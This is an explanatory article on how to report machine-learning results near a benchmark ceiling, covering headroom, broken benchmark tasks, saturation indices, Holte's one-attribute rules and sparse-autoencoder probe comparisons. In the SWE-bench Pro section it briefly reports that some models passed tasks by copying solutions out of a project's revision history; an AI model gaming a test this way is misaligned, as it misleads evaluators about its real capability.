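# How to report results when a simple baseline already reaches the top of the benchmark

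## What a baseline, a ceiling and a claim are

Machine-learning researchers compare methods by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The comparison becomes difficult when a simple, well-known method already gets nearly everything right. A new method can then score only a little higher, however good it is, and its developers have to decide what they can still claim about it.

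Suppose a test consists of 200 short customer messages, and the task is to identify the complaints. A simple classifier that counts words gets 196 right (98%). A new method that uses the internal state of a language model gets 198 right (99%). It corrects three of the word counter's four errors and adds one of its own. Both methods get the same 195 messages right and the same one wrong. The other four are discordant items, which one method gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference between 98% and 99% comes entirely from these four items.

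### Baseline, ceiling and headroom

The word counter is the baseline, a simpler or established method that researchers run on the same test for comparison. The ceiling is the highest score a method can get on the test in practice, and headroom is the difference between the baseline's score and the ceiling. If all 200 labels are correct, the ceiling is 100% and the headroom is four items, or two percentage points.

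Headroom depends on the system under test as well as on the items. *SimGuide* (2026), a paper on how to describe a user's preferences to an AI planning agent, ran the same five comparisons with three language models as the planner. The benchmark separated the conditions in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude had a perfect score on most of the tasks in four of the six conditions, so a better description of the user could improve little.

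The ceiling can also be below 100% because some items are faulty. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. A system writes code to make a described change, and the code is graded on tests the system has not seen. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

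An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Software agents then examined each one inside its project, and a researcher made the final call, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Experienced engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks got no deeper review, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space while its hidden test expected two, so a program that followed the instructions failed.

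The audit does not yield a number for the ceiling. Subtracting the broken tasks would put it at about 70%, but the best pass rate on those same public tasks had already climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. "Broken" covers overly strict tests, which reject correct code, but also tests that check too little of the requested feature, which let incomplete code through (the engineers chose this second fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, the agents for 4.1%). A system can also pass an unfair task if it has seen the original answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions out of a project's revision history. Because of the broken tasks, a score of 80% can't be read as 20 points short of perfect.

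RVL-CDIP is a document classification collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the whole collection and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. If the test pages have the same error rate, a classifier that always named the right category would score roughly 89.5%, and the nine points above that would have to come from reproducing wrong labels. A model can learn to reproduce them from the training pages, and this is easier because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

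The same thing can happen on a small scale with the customer messages. Suppose two of the 200 labels are wrong, both among the word counter's four "errors". A method that was always right would then score 198, the same as the new method. But the new method "corrected" three of those four errors, so at least one of its corrections agrees with a wrong label. This is plausible because near the top of a test, the remaining errors tend to fall on bad items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen for difficulty, and found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images that the audit flagged as mislabeled.

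### Performance, mechanism and usefulness

With the two scores in hand, the builders of the new method might write several quite different sentences.

A performance claim is that one method scores better than, worse than or the same as another on a stated test: "The new method classifies more of these 200 messages correctly than the word counter does." A mechanism claim is about how a system produces its output, such as which component carries which information: "The language model marks a message as a complaint along one direction in its middle layers and uses that direction when it writes a reply." A usefulness claim is that a method helps someone do a task better than the alternatives they already have: "A support team that sorts its mail with the new method answers complaints sooner than one that uses the word counter."

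The scores of 198 and 196 directly test only the performance claim. The new method did get more of these 200 messages right, but the claim that it does better on customer messages in general needs a statistical test, and a two-message margin is small. The scores provide little evidence about the mechanism claim, because the new method would score 198 whether the language model uses the direction or merely contains it. The usefulness claim also depends on quantities the test didn't measure, such as the cost of running a language model on every message and the time the team loses to false alarms.

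People easily confuse these claims because "our method works" can mean any of them. Distinguishing them matters most near the ceiling, where the lack of headroom limits what anyone can learn from comparing scores but does not by itself limit what they can learn from changing something inside the network.

### Looking inside a network

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Mechanism claims are about these numbers, and three tools for studying them appear throughout the literature.

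A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To build one for the customer messages, a researcher would run a few thousand labelled messages through the language model, save the activations at one layer, fit a linear classifier to them and test it on held-out messages. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about which messages are complaints, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

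A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a different problem, which is that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activation dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives this overlap as the reason a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The SAE is a second network that approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This is written x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , where the d's are the learned directions and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given input. There are usually far more directions than x has dimensions. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately and for using few directions at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and name it, for instance "complaint".

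The name given to an SAE feature is a hypothesis. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind interpretability methods, lists three assumptions a reader has to accept before taking the name at face value: the SAE has found the directions the model itself uses rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, each direction represents one coherent concept, and that concept does not break down into simpler ones.

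A causal intervention changes an internal part of the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest version, ablation, removes a component or sets it to a neutral value. Activation patching is more selective. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the usual form, which uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one that stops the model from giving the original answer. The researcher saves the activations from the clean prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt while copying the saved activations into one chosen place. If the original answer comes back, that place has some causal influence on it.

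*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on a vision model that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. To find which parts of the network drive the answer "vacuum cleaner", the experiment replaces the activations of one feed-forward module at a time with those saved from a different run, and tracks the model's scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain". Testing each module takes a full extra run of the network, so for large models researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient instead, which is called attribution patching.

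How strong a claim about a mechanism can be depends on which of these tools produced the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer only correlate with refusal, the researcher can't conclude that the layer computes refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that they influence refusal, but not that they are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will be the same on new kinds of attack.

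None of this is a performance claim on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares common statements about SAEs with the published evidence. For "SAEs improve classification", it finds positive results on particular tasks and mixed results for probing in general. It says that anyone making such a claim should give the competing methods the same labelled data and the same chance to select their best variant.

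### When a benchmark is saturated

A heavily used benchmark can fail to separate the best models in a whole field, just as the 200-message test fails to separate two methods. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are bunched together well below that ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated. The distinction matters because stagnation can end. In the slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models clustered for a time and a later breakthrough could separate them again.

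*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines saturation more broadly than Akhtar and colleagues do, as any loss of discriminative range among the models of interest, "often but not always near a scale ceiling". This definition includes most of what Akhtar and colleagues would call stagnation.

To put a number on it, Akhtar and colleagues compute an index from public leaderboards, as follows.

1. Take the five best scores. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅.
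2. Replace the number of test items n by a smaller "effective" size, m = n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which makes m the square root of n.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference between the two scores, meaning the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce: SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ].
4. Divide the actual gap by it to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. The index is exp(−R²). It is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise.

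They call values of 0.7 or more "high" and values of 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The second step greatly affects the result. If the best model scores 97% on a benchmark of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 95%, they differ by 200 items. The table gives the index under the default α and the two extreme settings the paper also tries.

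| α | Effective size | Standard error | Normalised range | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.277 | 0.07 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 100 | 0.0277 | 0.72 | 0.59 | moderate |
| 1 (no discount) | 10,000 | 0.00277 | 7.2 | practically 0 | very low |

Every row uses the same scores and items. With the default discount, the gap between the two models is less than one standard error, so they count as statistically similar under the paper's criterion (a gap of up to 1.96 standard errors). Without the discount, the gap is more than seven standard errors, and almost any statistician would readily call the models different on this test.

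Akhtar and colleagues chose the discount because their benchmarks run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with raw sizes the largest ones would show almost no saturation whatever their scores. That reason is sensible for ranking benchmarks against each other, but it is not evidence that a 10,000-item test is as noisy as a 100-item one. A better defence would be that leaderboard scores also shift with prompt wording and test set-up, and a bigger test does not average those shifts away. But one would then want to measure the shifts, and nothing suggests that they match the square root of n.

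So whether scores count as "indistinguishable" in this index depends on a convention. In the paper's sensitivity check, dropping the discount leaves the order of the 60 benchmarks largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only eleven of them (18.3%) stay in the same band. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with top-five scores between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92 by default but about 0.14 without the discount, which counts as low on the paper's scale. The order is therefore fairly reliable, but the band labels depend heavily on the discount. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) nonetheless adopts the defaults unchanged and applies the index to seven writing benchmarks.

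The count of 29 also needs care, because the definition of saturation has two conditions and the formula tests only whether the top scores are bunched together. The formula takes the highest score anyone has reached as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%, and the paper itself describes this as stagnation. It is fair to say that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks no longer separate the top five models, on a discounted test size, but not that nearly half are solved. The paper's finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly arithmetic, because even after the discount a larger n shrinks the standard error and lowers the index.

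Another way to measure what a test can still resolve needs no discount, but it needs the results for each item. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "effective size", but for the number of items on which the systems under comparison differ. For the word counter and its rival, that number is four. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ten best entries on the public leaderboard all solve the same 285 and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 tasks to rank them by. The top two entries, which solve 396 tasks each, differ on 36.

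## The view that a tie at the ceiling shows nothing about the methods

On this view, a tie at the ceiling is information about the test set and should not change anyone's opinion of either method. Suppose the new method for sorting customer messages is far better than the word counter at handling sarcasm, misspelling and long email threads. The 200 test messages contain almost none of these, so both methods score about 98%. They would also both score about 98% if the new method were no better at anything, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

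Much of the argument for this view grew out of one experiment from the early 1990s.

### Holte's one-attribute rules

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared a very simple learner, 1R, with C4, then a state-of-the-art program for building decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example by checking one attribute after another, and the result of each check determines the next one. A 1R rule checks only one attribute. 1R builds a candidate rule for each attribute by assigning every value its most common class in the training data, then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors.

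The comparison used 16 datasets. Fourteen came from a public collection at the University of California at Irvine that was widely used in machine-learning papers of the time, and the other two were altered versions of datasets among those fourteen. For each dataset, Holte trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the examples, measured their accuracy on the remaining third, and averaged over 25 such splits. The table gives some of the results in per cent, and its first column of figures is the score for always guessing the most common class.

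| Dataset | Most common class | 1R | C4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| Congressional votes, best attribute deleted | 61.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 2.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 3.3 |
| Soybeans | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 | 16.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 | 31.6 |
| Mean of all 16 | 60.0 | 80.2 | 85.9 | 5.7 |

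The soybean and chess endgame datasets account for more than half of 1R's total shortfall against C4. On the other 14 datasets, 1R was 3.1 points behind on average, although it used only one attribute and C4 could use any number.

Holte then asked how much 1R could gain from choosing better among its candidate rules. To find an upper bound, he measured every candidate on the test examples and took the best. This bound, 1R*, averages 83.8%, about two points below C4. Holte points out that if a system is already close to such a bound on every available dataset, no experiment on those datasets can detect an improvement in how it chooses. He suggests that researchers compute the bound before starting a large comparison, since it may show that little improvement is possible.

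1R* can't be used in practice because it picks its rule using the test answers. On a small dataset, this raises its score a good deal by chance. One of the 16 datasets has only 57 examples, so each test set holds 19, and the best of up to 16 rules on 19 examples will look better than it is. On that dataset, 1R* scores 87.4% and 1R scores 71.5%.

### Ceilings come from the test problems

Two years later, the computer scientist Paul Cohen used Holte's numbers in a textbook on experimental methods. *Ceiling and Floor Effects* (Cohen, 1995) starts with MYCIN, an early medical program that recommended treatments. A panel of judges found about 65% of its recommendations acceptable, and about the same share of those from human experts. It is reasonable to conclude that the program and the experts were about equally good, because a better program could have scored up to 35 points higher. If both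 had scored 100%, that conclusion would not follow, because even a better program could not have scored higher.

Cohen's other example involves Phoenix, a planner for fighting simulated forest fires. It takes about 20 hours to contain a fire, and a new scheduling algorithm saves 30 minutes. Of those 20 hours, 19 don't depend on scheduling: 2 to notice the fire, 1 to choose a plan, 4 to drive the bulldozers out, and 12 to cut two segments of fireline. The new algorithm therefore saves half of the one hour that any scheduler could save, though it looks like a failure when reported as a 2.5% improvement.

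Cohen argues that the old scheduler is not necessarily excellent just because it comes within an hour of the minimum. It did well on these fires, possibly for reasons unrelated to its quality, and it might do much worse in a slightly different scenario. He attributes ceiling effects to poorly chosen test problems, whatever the quality of the control program.

The voting data in Holte's table fit this account. C4 leads by 0.4 points with all the attributes available, and by 2.6 with the most informative one deleted. The programs and the examples were the same in both cases. Anyone who saw only the original version would have called the two methods equal and missed that C4 does better when no single attribute is enough.

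Cohen (1995), in *Bounding Performance*, estimates that the highest practical accuracy on the Irvine datasets is roughly 87%, against about 84% for 1R*, and offers two explanations for the small average gap. The datasets may be typical of classification problems, in which case the simplest and the most sophisticated algorithms generally differ by only two or three points. Or C4 and its relatives may be at the ceiling on these datasets, in which case the differences will grow once researchers introduce harder ones.

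The 87% figure deserves some suspicion. *Ceiling Effects*, a set of lecture slides on the same example, takes the better of the C4 and 1R* scores on each dataset and averages them to get 87.4%. A ceiling built from the scores of the two methods under comparison can't show that a third method would do no better. On the breast cancer data C4 reaches 72%, and few published systems had beaten the accuracy of always predicting the most common class by more than two points. The attributes may not contain enough information to do better, or perhaps nobody had yet found the right method, in which case Akhtar and colleagues would call the dataset stagnated rather than saturated.

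Holte favours the explanation that the datasets are typical. He looked into where each one came from and judged that nine of the 16 represent, or very probably represent, practical problems. Only two, chess endgames and soybeans, looked engineered to be easy for learning programs, and 1R did worst on those. This is a good answer to the suspicion that simple rules do well only because researchers prepared the data for them. It doesn't rule out a ceiling effect, though, and Holte himself says the collection contains no hard problems such as predicting protein structure.

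The two explanations also answer different questions. If someone wants to classify mushrooms, it is useful to know that one attribute gives 98.4% accuracy, however C4 performs on other problems. The claim that a tie shows nothing is strongest when it is about how the methods perform in general, on problems outside the test.

Another reason not to read too much into the small gap is that C4 and the one-feature rule were doing nearly the same thing on much of the data. In Holte's paper, C4 checks 2.3 attributes to classify a typical example. Cohen says that C4's rules use 6.6 features on average, which makes the near-tie look remarkable, but 6.6 is Holte's figure for the average *maximum* depth of the trees.

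### Why more runs do not help

Researchers who get a tie often rerun the same test several times to reduce the noise. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a theorem about when this cannot work.

They place every test item on a scale of difficulty z from 0 to 1. A method's performance curve s(z) is its chance of getting an item of difficulty z right. If the n items have difficulties z₁, …, zₙ, the expected score is the average of s(z₁), …, s(zₙ), so it depends on the curve only at those points. Let G be the widest stretch of the scale with no items, counting the stretches below the easiest item and above the hardest. An improvement means the new curve exceeds the old one by at least some amount a throughout an interval of width w.

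A statistical test looks at the results and decides whether there was an improvement. It has a false-alarm rate of at most α, commonly 5%, which is how often it reports an improvement when nothing has changed. Its power is how often it reports an improvement that is real. The theorem concerns the power a test can guarantee, wherever on the scale the improvement lies:

- If w is smaller than G, the best guaranteed power of any valid test is α, however many times the researchers repeat each item.
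- If w is larger than G, the guaranteed power approaches 100% as the number of repeats grows.

The proof of the first part constructs an improvement that the test can't detect. It starts with a method that gets every item right with the same probability c, then raises this probability to c + a only inside the empty stretch. The method has improved, but its chance of success on every test item is still c, so the results have the same probability distribution as before. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time will therefore report this improvement at most 5% of the time. A test can always reach 5% by ignoring the results and reporting an improvement at random one time in twenty.

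For the second part, an interval wider than every empty stretch must contain at least one item. On that item, the old and new success rates differ by at least *a*, and enough repeated runs will reveal the difference.

When methods tie at the ceiling, the gap in the benchmark that matters is the one above its hardest item. Suppose a method is nearly perfect on problems up to that difficulty and fails on harder ones. If a new version improves only on the harder ones, no number of runs on the existing items will reveal the change. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would not reveal it either, because it would also use only those items.

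The theorem describes the worst case. A method that does better on very hard problems will often do slightly better on moderately hard ones too, and some of those may be on the test. But even then, the gain can be hard to see in the average score. If a 500-item test has ten hard items and a new method raises the success rate on them by 30 percentage points, the average score rises by 0.6 points.

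Sun and colleagues also measured the gaps in the difficulty scale of 25 existing benchmarks, estimating each item's difficulty from how a range of language models performed on it. In eight of the benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. These measurements do not detect ceilings, though, because the paper rescales each benchmark so that its hardest item has difficulty 1, which leaves no room for a gap above that item. For example, the widest gap in MATH-500 is only 0.058, although the best models are close to its ceiling.

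### Checking for headroom before comparing

If a test may be unable to show a difference, it makes sense to check that before running the comparison. Chen (2026) learned this from an experiment in *AutoTuneBench* with an AI agent that rewrites GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, to make them run faster. The experiment tested whether the agent does better when it also receives profiler output, which reports how the kernel uses the hardware. The agent made 20 attempts with this output and 20 without.

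The best kernel took 2.4957 milliseconds with the profiler and 2.4840 without, a difference of 0.5%, which is within the variation between runs. In both conditions, the first attempt came within 5% of the eventual best. The task has a physical limit near 2.48 milliseconds, and any competent first proposal reaches it by merging several operations into one. Chen also tried a program that picks at random from five ready-made edits. It reached 2.4713 milliseconds because its first pick happened to be the merged operation.

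Chen concludes that "headroom screening must precede comparison". This advice comes from the failed experiment and is not one of the benchmark's formal checks. The random program suggests an easy way to screen, which is to run a trivial baseline first and make the comparison elsewhere if that baseline reaches the best known score.

The tie is weaker evidence than Chen suggests, because both conditions were invalid under the experiment's own plan. The plan, fixed in advance, required at least 15 usable attempts per condition, and the agent produced 14 with the profiler and 11 without. The case for a physical limit therefore rests mostly on three different searches having stopped at almost the same time, which is still fairly persuasive.

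Headroom may also not be real, if nothing could reach the declared ceiling. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) checks for this in a benchmark of methods that repair software documentation. An AI agent has to use 20 tools, and the description of each contains one deliberate fault. Huang also wrote a correct description of each tool and declared an ideal number of calls for its tasks. The main score is the number of calls the agent makes divided by the ideal number, with 25 calls counted for a wrong answer, so a perfect score is 1.

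Before testing any repair method, Huang gives the agent the correct texts and checks that it makes the ideal number of calls. With one tool, the weaker of two models makes 1.46 times the ideal number in all six runs, because the correct text mentions a confirming call that the tasks don't need. Without this check, a reader would blame the repair methods for the extra calls.

An earlier benchmark of Huang's, SPRING-2, did much worse. Even with perfect documentation, the agent scored 3.43 times the ideal and completed 51 of 60 tasks. One repair method closed 58% of the distance to the ideal, while perfect documentation closed 37%. Huang abandoned a study planned on SPRING-2 because methods could beat perfect documentation, so it could not serve as the ceiling for measuring them.

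SPRING-5 also checks for missing headroom. If a model gets within 1.35 times the ideal even with the faulty text, there is little left to repair. Four of the 20 tools meet this condition with the stronger model, although the weaker one needed 4.0 to 18.3 times the ideal on the same four. Huang names these tools so that readers can discount them. If they are included, a method that removed half the excess calls on the other 16 tools and none on these four would show an average reduction of 40% rather than 50%.

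### Harder tests and gains from chance

The usual remedy for a ceiling is a harder test. Researchers have, for example, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders under more difficult conditions. A quick way to make a test harder is to keep only the items that the current method got wrong, but this can produce a difference between methods where none exists.

With the customer messages, that leaves four items. The word counter scores 0% because only the items it failed were kept. The new method gets three right and scores 75%. The one message that only the new method got wrong is excluded, because the word counter had it right. Without any new data, a near-tie of 196 to 198 has turned into an overwhelming win for the new method.

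The same thing happens with a model whose answers depend partly on luck. Suppose there are 1,000 questions. Model A always solves 700 of them, never solves 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. On a typical run it fails the 100 it never solves and 100 of the even-chance questions. A researcher keeps those 200 failures as the new test. Model B has the same abilities as A, but its results vary independently. Model C matches B but also solves 20 of the questions that A never solves. The table shows the expected scores.

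| | All 1,000 questions | The 200 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, original run | 80% | 0% |
| Model A, run again | 80% | 25% |
| Model B | 80% | 25% |
| Model C | 82% | 35% |

The top score rises from 0% to 35% between the test's launch and model C's arrival. Only ten of those percentage points reflect greater ability, and the other 25 would have come from running model A a second time.

Cohen (1995), in *Regression Effects*, explains this by treating each score as a true value plus a chance value. Many of the lowest scores are low partly through bad luck, and on a second attempt the luck will on average be better. In his example, a researcher retests a modified program on only the ten problems, out of 100, where the original did worst. The scores go up, as they would have without the modification.

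shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post for people who design benchmarks, gives a more extreme case. If a designer keeps the 30% of items that one model failed, and a later model's errors are independent of the first one's, the later model should score 70% on a test launched at 0%. The post says plainly that errors are not independent in practice, and some of the discarded items may really have been easier. If the two models failed exactly the same items, the later one would score 0%. Real cases lie somewhere between, and the launch score alone doesn't show where.

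Cohen's remedy is to rank the problems by their original scores and take every tenth one. This removes the bias, but at a ceiling it also brings back the easy items. In that case it is better to make the selection depend less on luck. If the researcher in the example had run model A ten times and kept only the questions it failed every time, a question it had an even chance of answering correctly would have been kept with probability 1 in 1,024, so practically none of the 200 would have remained.

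Repeated runs don't remove the advantage of a rival that has different weaknesses. To remove it, the selection should rely on several models, none of which is a method in the comparison. Sun and colleagues use language models to rewrite existing questions at a chosen difficulty. They come closer to this approach because they estimate the difficulty from a panel of models and have people check the final items. However, their procedure targets gaps between existing items, so it doesn't extend a test beyond its hardest question.

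shash42 adds a condition that no selection procedure can guarantee. Designers should understand *why* the items they keep are harder than the ones they remove, because later progress on the test will probably come from whatever that difference is. If the remaining customer messages are hard mainly because they contain spelling mistakes, a method can win by correcting spelling.

Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by using tasks that have no top score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check, and optimisation tasks on which a system can keep improving after it passes the human baseline. Its examples include AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well a system can train a smaller model.

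Such tasks can still have a ceiling, as Chen's kernel did at 2.48 milliseconds, and the designers may not know where it is until several methods stop there. PostTrainBench has a different weakness, according to shash42. Its two best systems at the time of the post, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, mostly trained the smaller model on worked answers from a stronger one. Success therefore depends heavily on finding the best recent model to copy from, so a clear lead on the benchmark may be weak evidence of skill at training models in other ways.

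## The view that a tie counts against the more complex method

Suppose a team has to start sorting customer messages tomorrow. A simple word-counting method sorts 196 of 200 test messages correctly, and so does a method that uses a language model's activations. The tie may be weak evidence about which method is better in general, but the second method needs a language model, the hardware to run it and someone who can maintain both. On this view, the team should use the word-counting method unless someone shows that the more complex one has a benefit.

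This view puts the burden of proof on the more complex method: if it costs more or assumes more, it has to outperform the simpler one to justify its use, and in a tie it hasn't. The extra assumptions matter as well as the money. For example, a linear probe assumes only that some direction in the activations separates the two classes. A probe built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also assumes that the SAE has split the activations into pieces that suit the task.

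The argument doesn't require the two methods to be equally good, so Cohen's point that ceilings come from the test problems does not refute it. A ceiling can even strengthen the argument. Let h be the headroom, N the number of messages the team receives, v the value of sorting one more message correctly, and c the extra cost of the complex method. Even a perfect method sorts only hN more messages correctly, so the complex method can't pay for itself unless hNv is greater than c. With 2% headroom and 10,000 messages a month, the gain is at most 200 messages a month. If the extra monthly cost is more than those 200 are worth, the team needs no further experiment, provided its real messages resemble the test.

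### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It tests their usefulness by asking whether someone who can already train ordinary probes would get better results by having SAE probes as well.

They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness, whether a named athlete plays basketball, or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and saved the activations from layer 20 at the last token (a word or part of one). They then trained five standard methods to predict the label from these activations: logistic regression, regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

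An SAE probe requires more steps. It first passes the activations through the SAE, which gives a value for each of its thousands of features. It then averages each feature's value over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, and keeps the k features whose averages differ most. A logistic regression predicts the label from only those k values. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 and k = 128.

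They scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", has three steps.

1. Train the five ordinary methods, pick the one with the best AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on the test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the five and pick the best on the validation data again. Record the test AUC of whichever method wins.
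3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The result can be negative. If an SAE probe beats logistic regression by 0.96 to 0.95 on the validation data but loses by 0.93 to 0.94 on the test data, having it in the toolkit lowers the test score by 0.01. The design therefore gives no credit for a test win that the validation data didn't predict. It also avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that did best on the test data.

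With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. On the other 99, the pick was the same with or without SAEs, so their scores did not change. The average loss on the 14 must therefore have been about eight times the average loss across all 113.

### Datasets with no room for a winner

On many of these datasets, there was little or no room to improve on the baseline. The paper gives detailed scores for 46 of them. Plain logistic regression has an AUC of at least 0.990 on 21 of those, including 11 where it rounds to 1.000.

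The table shows six of the 46. The first two columns of scores use only the last token. A pooled SAE probe uses each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and an attention probe, which doesn't use an SAE, learns which tokens to rely on.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | SAE probe | Pooled SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Code written in C | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
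| Text mentions a living room | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Historical figure was a politician | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.760 |

All nine probe variants in the paper's comparison score 1.000 on fake news. A practitioner can use logistic regression there, but the tie is not evidence about whether SAE features work better on harder problems.

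Some of the near-perfect scores also come from shortcuts. On three news-topic datasets, a single SAE feature reaches an AUC of about 0.99, although its description concerns mathematical and programming notation. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to text length. A high score on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the topic.

### Four ways to make the task harder

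An average over 113 datasets could hide an advantage if scores on half of them are at the ceiling. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the task harder in four ways. They expected SAEs to do well under these conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn something irrelevant.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
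| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
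| Shifted inputs | Test texts altered on eight datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression generally better |

The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resemble the test data and so are not a reliable basis for picking the best method.

In the scarce-data condition, validation scores also reach a ceiling. With only a handful of examples, most methods rank the validation data perfectly, so the procedure needs a rule for breaking ties. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAE probe when there was a tie. Under the burden-of-proof argument, they would have chosen the baseline, and the difference in test score would then have been zero wherever the methods tied. Choosing the SAE probe let them test whether SAEs had a benefit that the validation scores couldn't reveal, and they found no such benefit on average.

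They also found a reason for one of the failures on shifted inputs. In the living-room dataset, the altered test texts are in French. The most relevant SAE feature has an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts and 0.64 on the French ones. When they translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French. Its published description mentions living rooms and parlours but not that the feature depends on the language.

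One attempted fix was to remove features whose descriptions looked irrelevant, in case the probes had learned accidental patterns. This raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052 for two datasets and failed for a third. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

The core results, apart from those on shifted inputs, also held for Llama-3.1-8B, though SAE probes did better on a few datasets. Among eight SAE designs compared, newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

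### When the baseline gets stronger

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes pooled SAE features over the whole text, so Kantamneni and colleagues added pooling to their own comparison to see whether it explained the disagreement.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. Pooling raised this to 19.6%, but that comparison favored the SAE probes, which used every token while the ordinary probes still used one. When both kinds of probe could use either one token or the whole text, and the attention probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

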